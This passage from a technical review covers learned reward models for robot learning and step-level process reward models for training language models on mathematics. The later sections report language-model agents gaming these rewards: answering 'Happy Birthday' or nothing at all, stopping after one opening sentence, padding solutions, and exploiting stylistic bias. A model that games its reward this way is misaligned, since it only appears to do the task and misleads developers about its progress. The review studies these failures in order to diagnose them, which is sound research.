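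The researchers conclude that false positives do more harm than false negatives because the novelty-only run, which they treat as missing every instruction reward, did far better than the two runs with false positives. The same reasoning gives the opposite answer for agents without a novelty reward. Plain PPO also lacks every instruction reward, and it failed completely, while adding the exact reward raised its success rate to 100 per cent. Missing rewards did little harm in the novelty-only run only because the novelty reward gave the agent another way to explore.

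In a second experiment, the researchers removed some of the correct rewards or added one-off rewards of 0.1 at wrong places on the map, and the wrong rewards again did more harm. They varied both errors by percentage, but removing 20 per cent of a few targets is not the same size of error as adding rewards to 20 per cent of a whole map. The result is therefore better evidence that false positives are harmful than that they are generally worse than missing rewards.

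A shaping reward that matches the expert's instructions perfectly can still keep the agent on a poor route. PPO learned more slowly with the exact reward than with a novelty reward alone, because the instructions sent the agent down a ladder and along a conveyor belt. Agents rewarded for novelty discovered that they could jump straight to a rope.

### A one-time reward and the comparison with novelty

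The researchers' remedy, BIMI, gives the agent a single reward for each instruction, and only when the similarity score first crosses a threshold. The system then moves to the next instruction. They set the threshold using the scores of correctly matched pairs, so that it should accept at least 90 per cent of them.

The method then reduces the reward for instructions that the model marks as fulfilled too often. The reward for crossing the threshold is 1 − p, where p is the fraction of time steps in the previous round of training at which the model marked the instruction as fulfilled. If the model marked "climb the ladder" as fulfilled in 40 per cent of steps, the reward for that instruction drops to 0.6.

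BIMI limits the reward an agent can get from one false positive by preventing it from collecting that reward at every step. However, the false positive can still move the agent on to the next instruction. The threshold also controls how many correct attempts the model misses, not how many wrong ones it accepts. On Minigrid test data, about 27 per cent of the pairs that ELLM− accepted were wrong.

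The table compares agents that used the learned models. The score combines success rates across all instructions, and its scale differs between games. DEIR is the novelty reward.

| Extra reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with BIMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R with BIMI, and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
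| ELLM− | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM− with BIMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| ELLM− with BIMI, and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Without BIMI, both learned rewards did worse than no extra reward in every game, although the difference in Montezuma's Revenge was small. BIMI roughly tripled Pixl2R's score in Minigrid. DEIR alone is a more demanding baseline, since a developer could use novelty without a vision-language model. Combining BIMI with DEIR clearly beat DEIR alone only in Montezuma's Revenge. The difference was small in Minigrid, and the combination did much worse in Crafter.

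In Crafter, some of the problems would not show up in a test of the reward models' accuracy. Only about 2 per cent of the pairs that the models accepted on test data were wrong, the lowest share in the three games. But the fixed list of instructions did not cover events such as a zombie attack, and BIMI's reduction for frequent rewards discouraged actions that the agent has to repeat, such as drinking water.

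The scores measure early learning, because the agents trained for only 1 million frames in Minigrid and Crafter and 8 million in Montezuma's Revenge, a game that takes about a billion frames to master.

### RoboReward's scores for robot attempts

Robot datasets contain mostly successful demonstrations, so they include few failures for a reward model to learn from. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created examples of failure from successful videos. They paired a video with a different instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper into a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos short and kept the original instruction. Other models wrote and checked the new labels. The paper also used real failures from RoboArena, a project in which people score robots on tasks they choose themselves.

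The resulting 45,072 training examples have scores from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The researchers fine-tuned models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to predict the score from a video and an instruction. The test set has 2,831 human-checked examples. None of its original task descriptions appear in the training data, but its robots do, so the test measures transfer to new tasks much better than transfer to new robots.

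On the test set, the larger model was off by an average of 0.665 points. If all five scores were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would be off by 1.2. Its base model was off by 0.892, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained specifically for robotics, was off by 0.906. GPT-5 mini came close to the larger model at 0.691, but it had also helped make and filter the labels, which may have lowered its error.

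The 8-billion-parameter model's error varied widely around the average. It was 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place tasks, which had 2,384 training examples, and 1.39 on videos of two arms handling a towel, which had 161. Scarce data cannot be the whole explanation, because the error was only 0.47 on videos from a wheelchair-mounted arm, which had 168 training examples.

Artificial failures were essential for this breadth. Without them, the 4-billion-parameter model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. Its error on RoboArena videos hardly changed (0.806 with artificial failures, 0.797 without). Training on real failures from one type of robot had enabled the model to score that robot but not the others.

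Lee and colleagues then trained a real arm for 6,000 steps on each of two tasks that were new to the model. They used DSRL, which steers a pretrained policy by choosing the random noise it starts from. The only reward was the score at the end of each attempt, so this was not shaping in the strict sense. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Move toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
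|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward (8 billion) | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward produced most of the improvement that a human judge did. The paper's examples of misjudged success come from Gemini, which gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper slipped to the side of the handle and the drawer stayed shut. It gave only 2 to an attempt in which the robot opened the drawer. Another attempt scored 5 even though it ended with the toy monkey still hanging above the towel.

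The researchers asked Gemini to describe these videos. It identified the objects correctly, but for the closed drawer it described fingers gripping the handle and pulling, apparently filling in how such an action usually goes. This kind of error is especially harmful in a reward model, because an agent in training makes many attempts that begin correctly and then fail.

### Robometer's comparisons between attempts

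Progress labels are hard to assign to failed attempts. If a robot picks up a cup, drops it and picks it up again, its progress does not rise steadily with time. Liang and colleagues therefore also train their model, Robometer, to tell which of two videos fulfils an instruction better. A failed attempt can then be used without a progress label, by pairing it with a successful one that the model should rank higher. Other comparisons use a video of a different task, or part of a successful video played backwards to imitate a robot undoing its work.

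The training data contain more than a million videos from 21 types of robot or human body. For testing, the researchers recorded 976 new videos in six scenes at three institutions. The test videos show six bodies, including human hands, and three of the six do not appear in the training data.

The first measure is how closely predicted progress follows time in successful videos. The correlation was 0.94 in the new scenes, compared with 0.88 for both RoboReward models. On unseen videos from familiar datasets, it was 0.92, compared with 0.82 for the better RoboReward model. The paper reports an average gain in rank correlation of 14 per cent over earlier models. The gain over the strongest competitor was about 7 per cent in the new scenes and 12 per cent on the familiar datasets.

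The second measure is how well the final rewards rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. Kendall's τ measures this as the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Robometer scored 0.66 in the paper's text but 0.64 in its table, and the better RoboReward model scored 0.50. The claimed 32 per cent improvement in telling successful from suboptimal attempts matches the 0.66 figure, while 0.64 gives 28 per cent. Without ties, a τ of 0.64 means that 82 per cent of pairs are in the right order, compared with 75 per cent for 0.50.

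Only part of this gain comes from the larger dataset. Robometer's method still reached 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data. The researchers also removed parts of the training to see what each contributed in the new scenes.

| Training of the reward model | Correlation with time in successful videos | Ranking of attempts (τ) | Reward gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
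| Comparisons added | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Failed attempts also added | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The first column barely changes, while the other two improve greatly. A model can track progress almost perfectly in successful videos and still reward failures nearly as much as successes, a flaw that tests using only demonstrations cannot detect.

The researchers used Robometer to train a pretrained policy with DSRL on a real robot arm. The success rate rose from 20 to 85 per cent in at most 45 minutes, compared with 55 per cent with the smaller RoboReward model. On a two-stage task, it rose from 20 to 70 per cent with Robometer and did not improve with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. The setup used the reward model to decide when an attempt had succeeded, so this error rewarded the mistake and ended the attempt.

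Robometer also helped on a robot outside its training data, the small SO-101 arm. The researchers trained policies for two tasks from a fixed mixture of expert and clumsy demonstrations. With Robometer's reward, the success rate was on average 2.4 times that of the best alternative. The reward worked best at a discount factor of 0.9, the lowest they tried, which suggests that it could guide the agent over short stretches.

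Robometer performed worse on RoboFAC, a separate dataset of robot failures, where τ was 0.44 without further training. Fine-tuning on about 11,000 RoboFAC videos raised τ to 0.80, while the underlying vision-language model reached only 0.10 after the same fine-tuning. Robometer's general training therefore carried over to RoboFAC, but fine-tuning on the new data improved its performance considerably.

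### Ranking accuracy and usefulness in training

A reward model can rank finished attempts perfectly and still lead a robot to learn the wrong behaviour. Suppose it gives 0.8 to a gripper hovering at the handle and 1.0 to an open drawer, and training sums this score over every step without discounting. An arm that hovers for 10 steps and then opens the drawer, which ends the attempt, collects 10 × 0.8 + 1 = 9, while one that hovers for 40 steps collects 40 × 0.8 = 32. The ranking test doesn't detect this problem because it compares only the final scores.

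More accurate reward models often lead to better training. Lee and colleagues tested reward models of varying quality on three simulated tasks and found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy on held-out attempts and the policy's final performance. Learned progress scores worked almost as well as the simulator's success signal, while a learned yes-or-no judgement of success worked much worse.

Liang and colleagues trained three versions of their model on four sets of simulated tasks and used them as rewards for new agents on two tasks from a fifth set. Over five seeds, agents learned faster with the versions that ranked attempts better. With the best version, they needed between a quarter and a half as much training as agents given only a success reward. This is direct evidence of transfer to new tasks, although the researchers had chosen two tasks that agents could eventually learn from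 the success reward alone.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result for Robometer in *RARM*. They compared Robometer's reward with their own and with a plain reward for success, training a pretrained policy on a two-armed robot, again with DSRL. The table shows successes in 30 trials after 90 training attempts.

| Task | Before training | Success reward | Robometer | RARM |
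|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand over object | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

Robometer's reward did worse than the success reward on the hand-over task after 30, 60 and 90 training attempts. Yang and colleagues attribute this to unreliable progress estimates. Robometer did help early on in the eraser task, with 13 successes after 30 training attempts, compared with 9 for the success reward.

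Robometer performed best in its developers' tests but not in a competitor's. Each group may have tuned its own method more carefully than the alternatives, and the two groups used different robots and tasks. Still, the results show that a strong average ranking does not guarantee a useful reward on a particular robot and task. Where a success reward is available, comparison with a short training run that uses only that reward would reveal such a failure.

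### RARM's confidence gate

RARM, a method by Yang and colleagues, starts from a single successful demonstration of the new task. A network scores how well five-frame clips match. It learned this from ordinary videos, without any robot data. In training, clips from the same part of a video counted as matches, while clips from other parts, from other videos or played backwards did not.

For a new task, the method first cuts the demonstration into overlapping clips and gives each a progress value between 0 and 1 according to its position. It also compares the demonstration with itself to set a confidence threshold for each clip. During training, it then repeats four steps:

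1. Compare the robot's latest clip with every clip of the demonstration and find the best match.
2. If the match scores below that clip's threshold, leave the recorded progress unchanged.
3. If the match is confident but no further along than before, also leave it unchanged.
4. If the match is confident and further along, raise the recorded progress and pay a reward of 1.

Suppose the demonstration has 20 clips and the robot's recorded progress is at clip 10. A confident match with clip 11 earns a reward. If the robot then drops the cloth, its latest clip probably matches nothing in the demonstration well, so the robot earns nothing. Picking the cloth up again earns nothing until the robot gets past clip 11. A single attempt can earn at most 20 rewards, and the robot cannot collect more by repeating the same movement.

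The gate is meant for states that look nearly finished but are physically wrong. Yang and colleagues compared one successful and one failed attempt at folding a cloth, giving reward whenever a reward model's output reached a new high. The failed attempt received 50 per cent as much reward as the successful one with RARM, 88 per cent with Robometer and 97 per cent with GVL, which uses progress estimates from a general vision-language model. Without the gate, RARM's figure was 189 per cent. This is a single pair of attempts, but in tests on two simulated tasks, agents also learned less well without the gate.

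In the main simulated comparison, the researchers trained agents from scratch on nine tasks with five seeds each, adding each model's reward to the task's own success signal. RARM had the best overall results. The researchers also tested recovery on the longer tasks by pushing the arm in a random direction during an attempt. RARM's agents succeeded in 95.6 per cent of attempts without a push and 48.2 per cent after a 20-centimetre push, compared with 48.8 and 23.7 per cent for Robometer's agents. This push roughly halved both success rates, so RARM's advantage at that distance came mainly from its higher success rate without a push. After 10-centimetre pushes, RARM's agents kept 83 per cent of their original success rate and Robometer's kept 71 per cent.

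The gate does not block confident mistakes. If an early clip strongly resembles clip 18, the robot earns one reward and its recorded progress jumps to 0.9, so it earns nothing for then doing the intervening steps correctly. The total reward also depends on how many clips the robot matches. An attempt that matches all 20 in order earns 20, while a faster one that matches every other clip earns 10. The agent may therefore prefer the slower method unless the reward for success is large enough or discounting makes up the difference.

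The opposite error occurs when the gate stays closed despite real progress. The thresholds come from the demonstration, so a different camera position or gripper could lower every match score and block the reward. Yang and colleagues expect large changes in body, viewpoint or scene to reduce performance. They also warn about tasks with repeated movements, in which the same image can belong to several stages, and about details such as a weak grip, which a camera may not show. A robot that finds a different way to do the task may also match the demonstration poorly.

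### Potentials from vision-language judgements

Müller and Kudenko's method turns a vision-language model's judgements of image pairs into a potential, which protects the agent's objective without filtering out doubtful rewards. Suppose the model repeated Gemini's error and gave the closed drawer a high score. If that score were the only reward at the end of an attempt, failure would earn as much as success. When the score is used as a potential, later shaping rewards cancel the gain from it by the end of the attempt. The best policy therefore stays the same even if every judgement is wrong, provided the scores are fixed.

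This protection requires a correct task reward. A simulator can provide one, but in the real-robot experiments with RoboReward and Robometer, the vision-language model judged success. No potential can correct an agent that wrongly receives the main reward for a closed drawer. A physical robot would need a person or a sensor, such as a switch on the drawer, to supply the success signal.

Errors in the model's judgements can also slow learning. When those judgements are no better than chance, as they were on Müller and Kudenko's drawer task, the potential provides no useful guidance and may lead the arm away from the handle. Single images can also be ambiguous, since a toy resting on a towel can look almost the same as one held just above it.

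The two safeguards also treat setbacks differently. If the robot drops the cloth, a potential subtracts the reward for the lost progress and restores it when the robot recovers. It does the same when a hand briefly blocks the camera and the score drops even though the robot has lost no progress, and these spurious changes in reward add noise to training. RARM's gate ignores the blocked view, but it also gives the robot no signal that dropping the cloth was a mistake.

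## Step-level reward models in language-model training

Developers can train a language model to solve mathematics problems much as they train a robot arm to open drawers. The task reward is typically 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. Because this reward arrives only at the end, a process reward model supplies a shaping reward for each step. The state is again the problem plus the text so far, but an action is now a whole step, such as a line of algebra, instead of a single token. The agent receives the step's score at its last token.

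The dynamics are the same for every problem, because writing a step always adds that step to the text. A learned reward therefore cannot fail because an action has a different effect in a new problem. Covering the possible states with training data is harder than in robotics. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token steps, so nearly every state is new to the reward model. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that the agent also moves further from the reward model's training data as it learns.

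### Labels from people and from sampled completions

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes PRM800K, a dataset of people's judgements of whether each step is correct. Such judgements become ambiguous after the first mistake. If one step claims that 3 × 4 = 15 and the next adds 2 to get 17, the addition is correct but its result is not. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) therefore labels all the text up to each step instead of the step alone, so every label from the first error onward is "wrong". *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes training on the position of the first error for the same reason.

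Math-Shepherd (2024) labels solution steps without human annotators. A language model completes the solution several times from a given step. The step's label is usually the fraction of these completions that reach the correct final answer (*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, 2026). A *hard* label is instead 1 if at least one completion reaches it and 0 if none does.

Both versions depend on the model that writes the completions. With eight completions, a step containing a mistake that the model corrects half the time has a 99.6 per cent chance of getting a hard label of 1. If a step is correct but the problem is so hard that the model solves it from there only 2 per cent of the time, the chance is only 15 per cent.

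*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows both kinds of error in a reward model trained on hard labels. In a solution about the prime factors of 10101, the model gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treated 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. In another solution, it gave only 40.3 to a step that correctly converted 212 from base 3 to 23.

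Xie and colleagues argue that a step's correctness should not depend on who continues the solution. This objection is sound if the score is meant to measure correctness. If the score is used as a potential, however, the agent needs the chance of reaching the right answer, because that is the value of the state. The score gives that value only for the model that wrote the completions, so it is too high for an agent that cannot repair the mistake about 481.

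To measure the disagreement with human labels, the researchers produced hard labels for part of PRM800K with seven Qwen2.5 models. The labels matched the human ones in 61 to 67 per cent of cases. Their F1 scores, which penalise both false alarms and misses, ranged from 0.52 to 0.70. A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters scored highest, while a general model with 32 billion scored only 0.55, so a larger model did not solve the problem. The researchers then used a second language model to find completions that succeeded only by revising the step being labelled, and counted those as failures. When the second model had 7 billion parameters, this raised F1 to between 0.68 and 0.73, though the method cannot fix the label of a correct step whose completions all fail.

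Human labels can be skewed toward "correct". If the first error in a solution comes at step 8, the solution supplies seven "correct" labels and one "wrong" one, and a reward model that approved every step would match 87.5 per cent of them. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) names this imbalance as one reason process reward models often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps.

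### Summed scores and differences between scores

Suppose a process reward model estimates the chance of a correct final answer. It gives 0.6 to the problem alone, then 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 after the three steps of a good solution. The table compares that solution with a padded version and with a text that only repeats the problem.

| Text | Score after each step | Sum | Total of the differences | Minimum |
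|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-step solution | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Problem restated twice, then the solution | 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Problem restated five times, no solution | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.6 |

If the agent receives the sum of the scores, padding increases its reward, and five restatements without a solution total more than the three-step solution. A task reward of 1 raises the solution's total to 3.4, but six restatements total 3.6.

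Rewarding the change in score at each step removes this incentive. A restatement that leaves the score at 0.6 gets no reward, and the intermediate scores cancel, as they do for any potential. The last score does not cancel, however, so a wrong solution that ends on 0.9 gets the same 0.3 as a right one that ends there. Setting the potential to zero once the answer is complete fixes this. Without discounting, every solution then gets −0.6 from shaping, and only the task reward separates right answers from wrong ones.

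Score differences can also help locate errors. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) compares the change in score over each step with a threshold to decide whether the step is correct. The test uses finished solutions, so it does not show how well an agent would learn from the differences.

Another safeguard is to reward good reasoning only when the result is right. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes a code-writing method that adds a reward for reasoning quality only if the final program is correct. If the reward model mistakes bad reasoning for good in a failed attempt, the agent gets no reward for it. However, the reasoning reward also can't help the agent until it writes its first correct program.

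### Rewarding the weakest step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replace the sum of step scores with the minimum. They argue that people who use process reward models to choose among finished solutions usually judge each solution by its worst step, so training should do the same. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score as its return, and later steps get a return of zero.

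To do this without rewriting the training code, they change each score r_i to

r_i* = r_i · exp(−r_i/T) / Σ exp(−r_j/T),

where the sum runs over all steps of the solution and T is 0.1 in the experiments. The weights favour low scores so strongly that the new scores add up to roughly the minimum. Scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, for example, add up to 1.8 before the change and 0.10 after it.

A solution from training shows how summing the step scores differs from taking their minimum. It began with three steps of planning, which the reward model scored highly, followed by six steps of working that contained errors. Summing made the planning more likely and the faulty working less likely, so the agent could earn reward by planning without solving anything. Taking the minimum made every step less likely and penalised the first incorrect step most.

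Using the minimum step score as the reward has the opposite weakness to using the sum. Adding steps can never raise the minimum, so padding doesn't help, but leaving out a difficult step can raise it because that step might have scored low. The minimum also lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping, and a wrong answer with no obviously weak step can receive a higher reward than a correct one.

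### Training runs after DeepSeek-R1

The 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason by reinforcement learning, listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. Cheng and colleagues note this and set out to find why such models had worked for choosing answers but not for training.

They trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it on about 8,000 competition problems. One group of agents received a reward only for correct answers, as in DeepSeek's R1-Zero experiment. Another received only the transformed step scores. A third received step scores on every problem and answer rewards on a tenth of them. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests at each agent's best checkpoint.

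| Starting model | Before training | Answer reward | Step reward | Step reward and a tenth of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Step rewards alone did about as well as answer rewards, and on one test agents with step rewards reached the same accuracy in about 30 per cent as many training steps. Combining the two did best on all three models. The largest gain, from 48.3 to 53.3 per cent average accuracy over five tests, came mostly from AMC23, a test of 40 questions, where accuracy rose from 60 to 82.5 per cent. The average on the other four tests rose only from 45.3 to about 46 per cent. The smaller gains on the other two models were spread over more tests.

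Agents trained on summed scores collapsed after 25 training steps, and by step 80 their average accuracy had dropped to about 30, well below the untrained model. Using the minimum instead of the sum delayed this failure but did not prevent it. In every run with step rewards alone, the agent eventually raised its score without solving problems, in one case after 270 training steps. It learned to answer with "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or with nothing at all. The reward model scores each step without taking into account whether anything follows it, so a harmless remark gets a high score even when it is the whole answer.

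Answer rewards on a tenth of the problems kept training stable, except in a run with double the weight on step scores. That run collapsed at training step 365, within five updates of the first long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct. The process reward model did not penalise the repetition either, because its training data contained no such text.

*ConsensusBench* (Yan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports another success with step-level rewards, although no learned model gives the scores. Several language models solve each problem, and one of them, GPT-5.2, then lists the intermediate conclusions that the correct solutions share. During training, a text-matching rule calculates the fraction of these conclusions that appear in the agent's solution. The rule leaves much less room for false positives than a neural network, but every new problem needs its own list.

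The most successful version first rewarded only the intermediate conclusions, then only the final answer. With a 4-billion-parameter model and DAPO, a standard training algorithm, it reached 66.6 per cent accuracy on the MATH-500 test, compared with 58.4 per cent for answer rewards alone. With the older GRPO algorithm, it raised MATH-500 accuracy from 54.4 to 62.4 per cent but lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 92.1 to 83.0 per cent.

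A version that averaged the two rewards produced much longer solutions. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the solutions were about six times as long as with answer rewards alone, while accuracy stayed at 76.7 per cent. Yan and colleagues did not compare their rule with a process reward model, so the experiment is evidence for step-level feedback in general but not for learned step scores.

### Rising scores without correct answers

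Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small language model on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, with process reward scores as the only reward. They tried two public reward models and combined the step scores differently for each.

Skywork's model estimates the chance of success, so the agent's reward was the model's score for the last step. This reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4 per cent. For a given problem, the last score differs only by a constant from the sum of the differences between successive scores. The result is therefore a warning against using these differences as the sole reward without setting the final potential to zero.

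Qwen's model is designed to detect the first error in a solution, so the agent's reward was the lowest score given to any solution step. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The agent had learned to write only a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no error, so there was no low-scoring step to reduce the reward.

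The Skywork agent's failure is harder to interpret because the problems may have been too difficult for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and there was no comparison agent trained on correct answers. Its scores on new problems do suggest that it exploited the reward model's bias towards certain wording. They averaged 0.641, up from 0.246 before training, but fell to 0.472 when another model rephrased the solutions without changing the mathematics. Tiwari and colleagues therefore attribute 43 per cent of the gain to style. That figure is approximate, since they did not report how much rephrasing would lower the scores of the original model's solutions.

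### Harder problems and other subjects

ProcessBench, a test from December 2024, measures whether a model can find the first error in a solution or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score is high only if the model does well on both faulty and correct solutions. The table shows results that Xie and colleagues compiled. The problems get harder from left to right, starting at school level and ending at olympiad level.

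| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd (7 billion) | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork (7 billion) | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM (7 billion) | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |

All four models do worse on olympiad problems than on school problems, but the drop varies widely. Skywork's score falls 50 points between GSM8K and Omni-MATH, and Qwen's falls 16. Qwen's developers filtered their completion-based labels and trained on about 1.5 million examples, compared with 445,000 for Math-Shepherd, so either cleaner labels or more data could explain their model's advantage. Math-Shepherd's main weakness is that it misses errors. On Omni-MATH, it located the first error in 14.2 per cent of faulty solutions but accepted 73.0 per cent of correct ones.

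Xie and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed at 128,000 solutions and improved only the labels and the training. They report that average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 to 57.4. Some of the F1 scores for their own models do not match the accuracies given beside them, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Even so, noisy labels seem to explain much of the weak results.

*EST-PRM* (2026) tested five public reward models on 4,687 solutions altered in ways that should not affect whether the steps are correct. Math-Shepherd's and Skywork's models reacted most to changes in step position, while Qwen's and DeepSeek's reacted most to added steps. A model that was more accurate on unaltered solutions could be less reliable on altered ones. An agent in training could find these weaknesses because it can easily add or move steps.

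These tests all use mathematics. *EST-PRM* leaves open whether the same weaknesses occur in code, dialogue or tasks with images. A step in a proof has a fairly definite meaning, and a final number is easy to check. Both kinds of step label are harder to obtain in subjects where neither is true, so success in mathematics is weak evidence for success elsewhere.

### Final answers and valid steps

Process reward models should be able to distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on solutions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote to school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming problems. It compared the models' scores with ratings of how valid the steps were, made by people with the help of arithmetic checks and code execution.

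The scores followed the correctness of the final answer much more closely than the validity of the steps. Solutions with flawed reasoning and a correct answer scored about as well as fully correct ones, while solutions with sound reasoning and a wrong answer scored almost as badly as those that were wrong throughout.

The high scores for lucky guesses are stronger evidence of a fault than the low scores for nearly correct solutions, because lucky guesses contain errors that a model of step correctness should have detected. A low score for a nearly correct solution may be justified if the last step contains a mistake, especially when the score is meant to predict success. The study pooled its three sources of problems, so it does not show whether the models did worse on code than on mathematics.

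Wang and colleagues propose a step reward that needs no labels. They add small random changes to the language model's internal state at the end of each step, and give a higher reward if the predicted answer stays stable and the state keeps its information. Combined with a reward for correct answers, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 68.6 to 71.8 per cent, while GRPO with answer rewards alone reached 69.6. Like the text-matching rule, this step reward helped without a trained process reward model.

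### Ranking finished solutions

Process reward models have worked better for choosing among finished solutions than as training rewards. Agents trained only on the scores of Cheng and colleagues' process reward model ended up writing "Happy Birthday", but the reward model did transfer to solutions written by a different language model, DeepSeek-7B. On the MATH test, a single DeepSeek-7B attempt was correct 42.4 per cent of the time. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, choosing the most common answer raised this to 57.4 per cent, and choosing the solution that the reward model scored highest raised it to 62.6 per cent.

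The benefit is smaller in other experiments. Xie and colleagues generated eight solutions per problem with language models of different sizes and used each of several reward models to select one. The table shows average accuracy over four mathematics tests for two of the language models and three of the reward models.

| Method of choosing | Solutions by a 3-billion model | Solutions by a 14-billion model |
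|---|---|---|
| Single answer, no choice | 59.8 | 72.7 |
| Most common answer | 66.3 | 75.8 |
| Math-Shepherd | 60.7 | 71.9 |
| Skywork | 65.4 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 65.6 | 76.1 |

Majority voting, which picks the most common answer, needs no reward model, so it is the relevant baseline for deciding whether to use one. Of these three reward models, only Qwen's beat it, by 0.3 points on the larger model's solutions. On the same solutions, the best of Xie and colleagues' own reward models beat majority voting by 0.1 points, and Math-Shepherd did worse than not selecting among the solutions.

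Ranking is safer than training because the reward model only scores solutions that already exist. An ordinary language model seldom answers a mathematics problem with a greeting, so a high score for greetings rarely affects which solution is chosen. In training, a high score for one greeting makes the agent more likely to write another, until it writes little else. Qwen's model was the best in this ranking comparison, but when Tiwari and colleagues used it in training, their agent learned to stop after its opening sentence.
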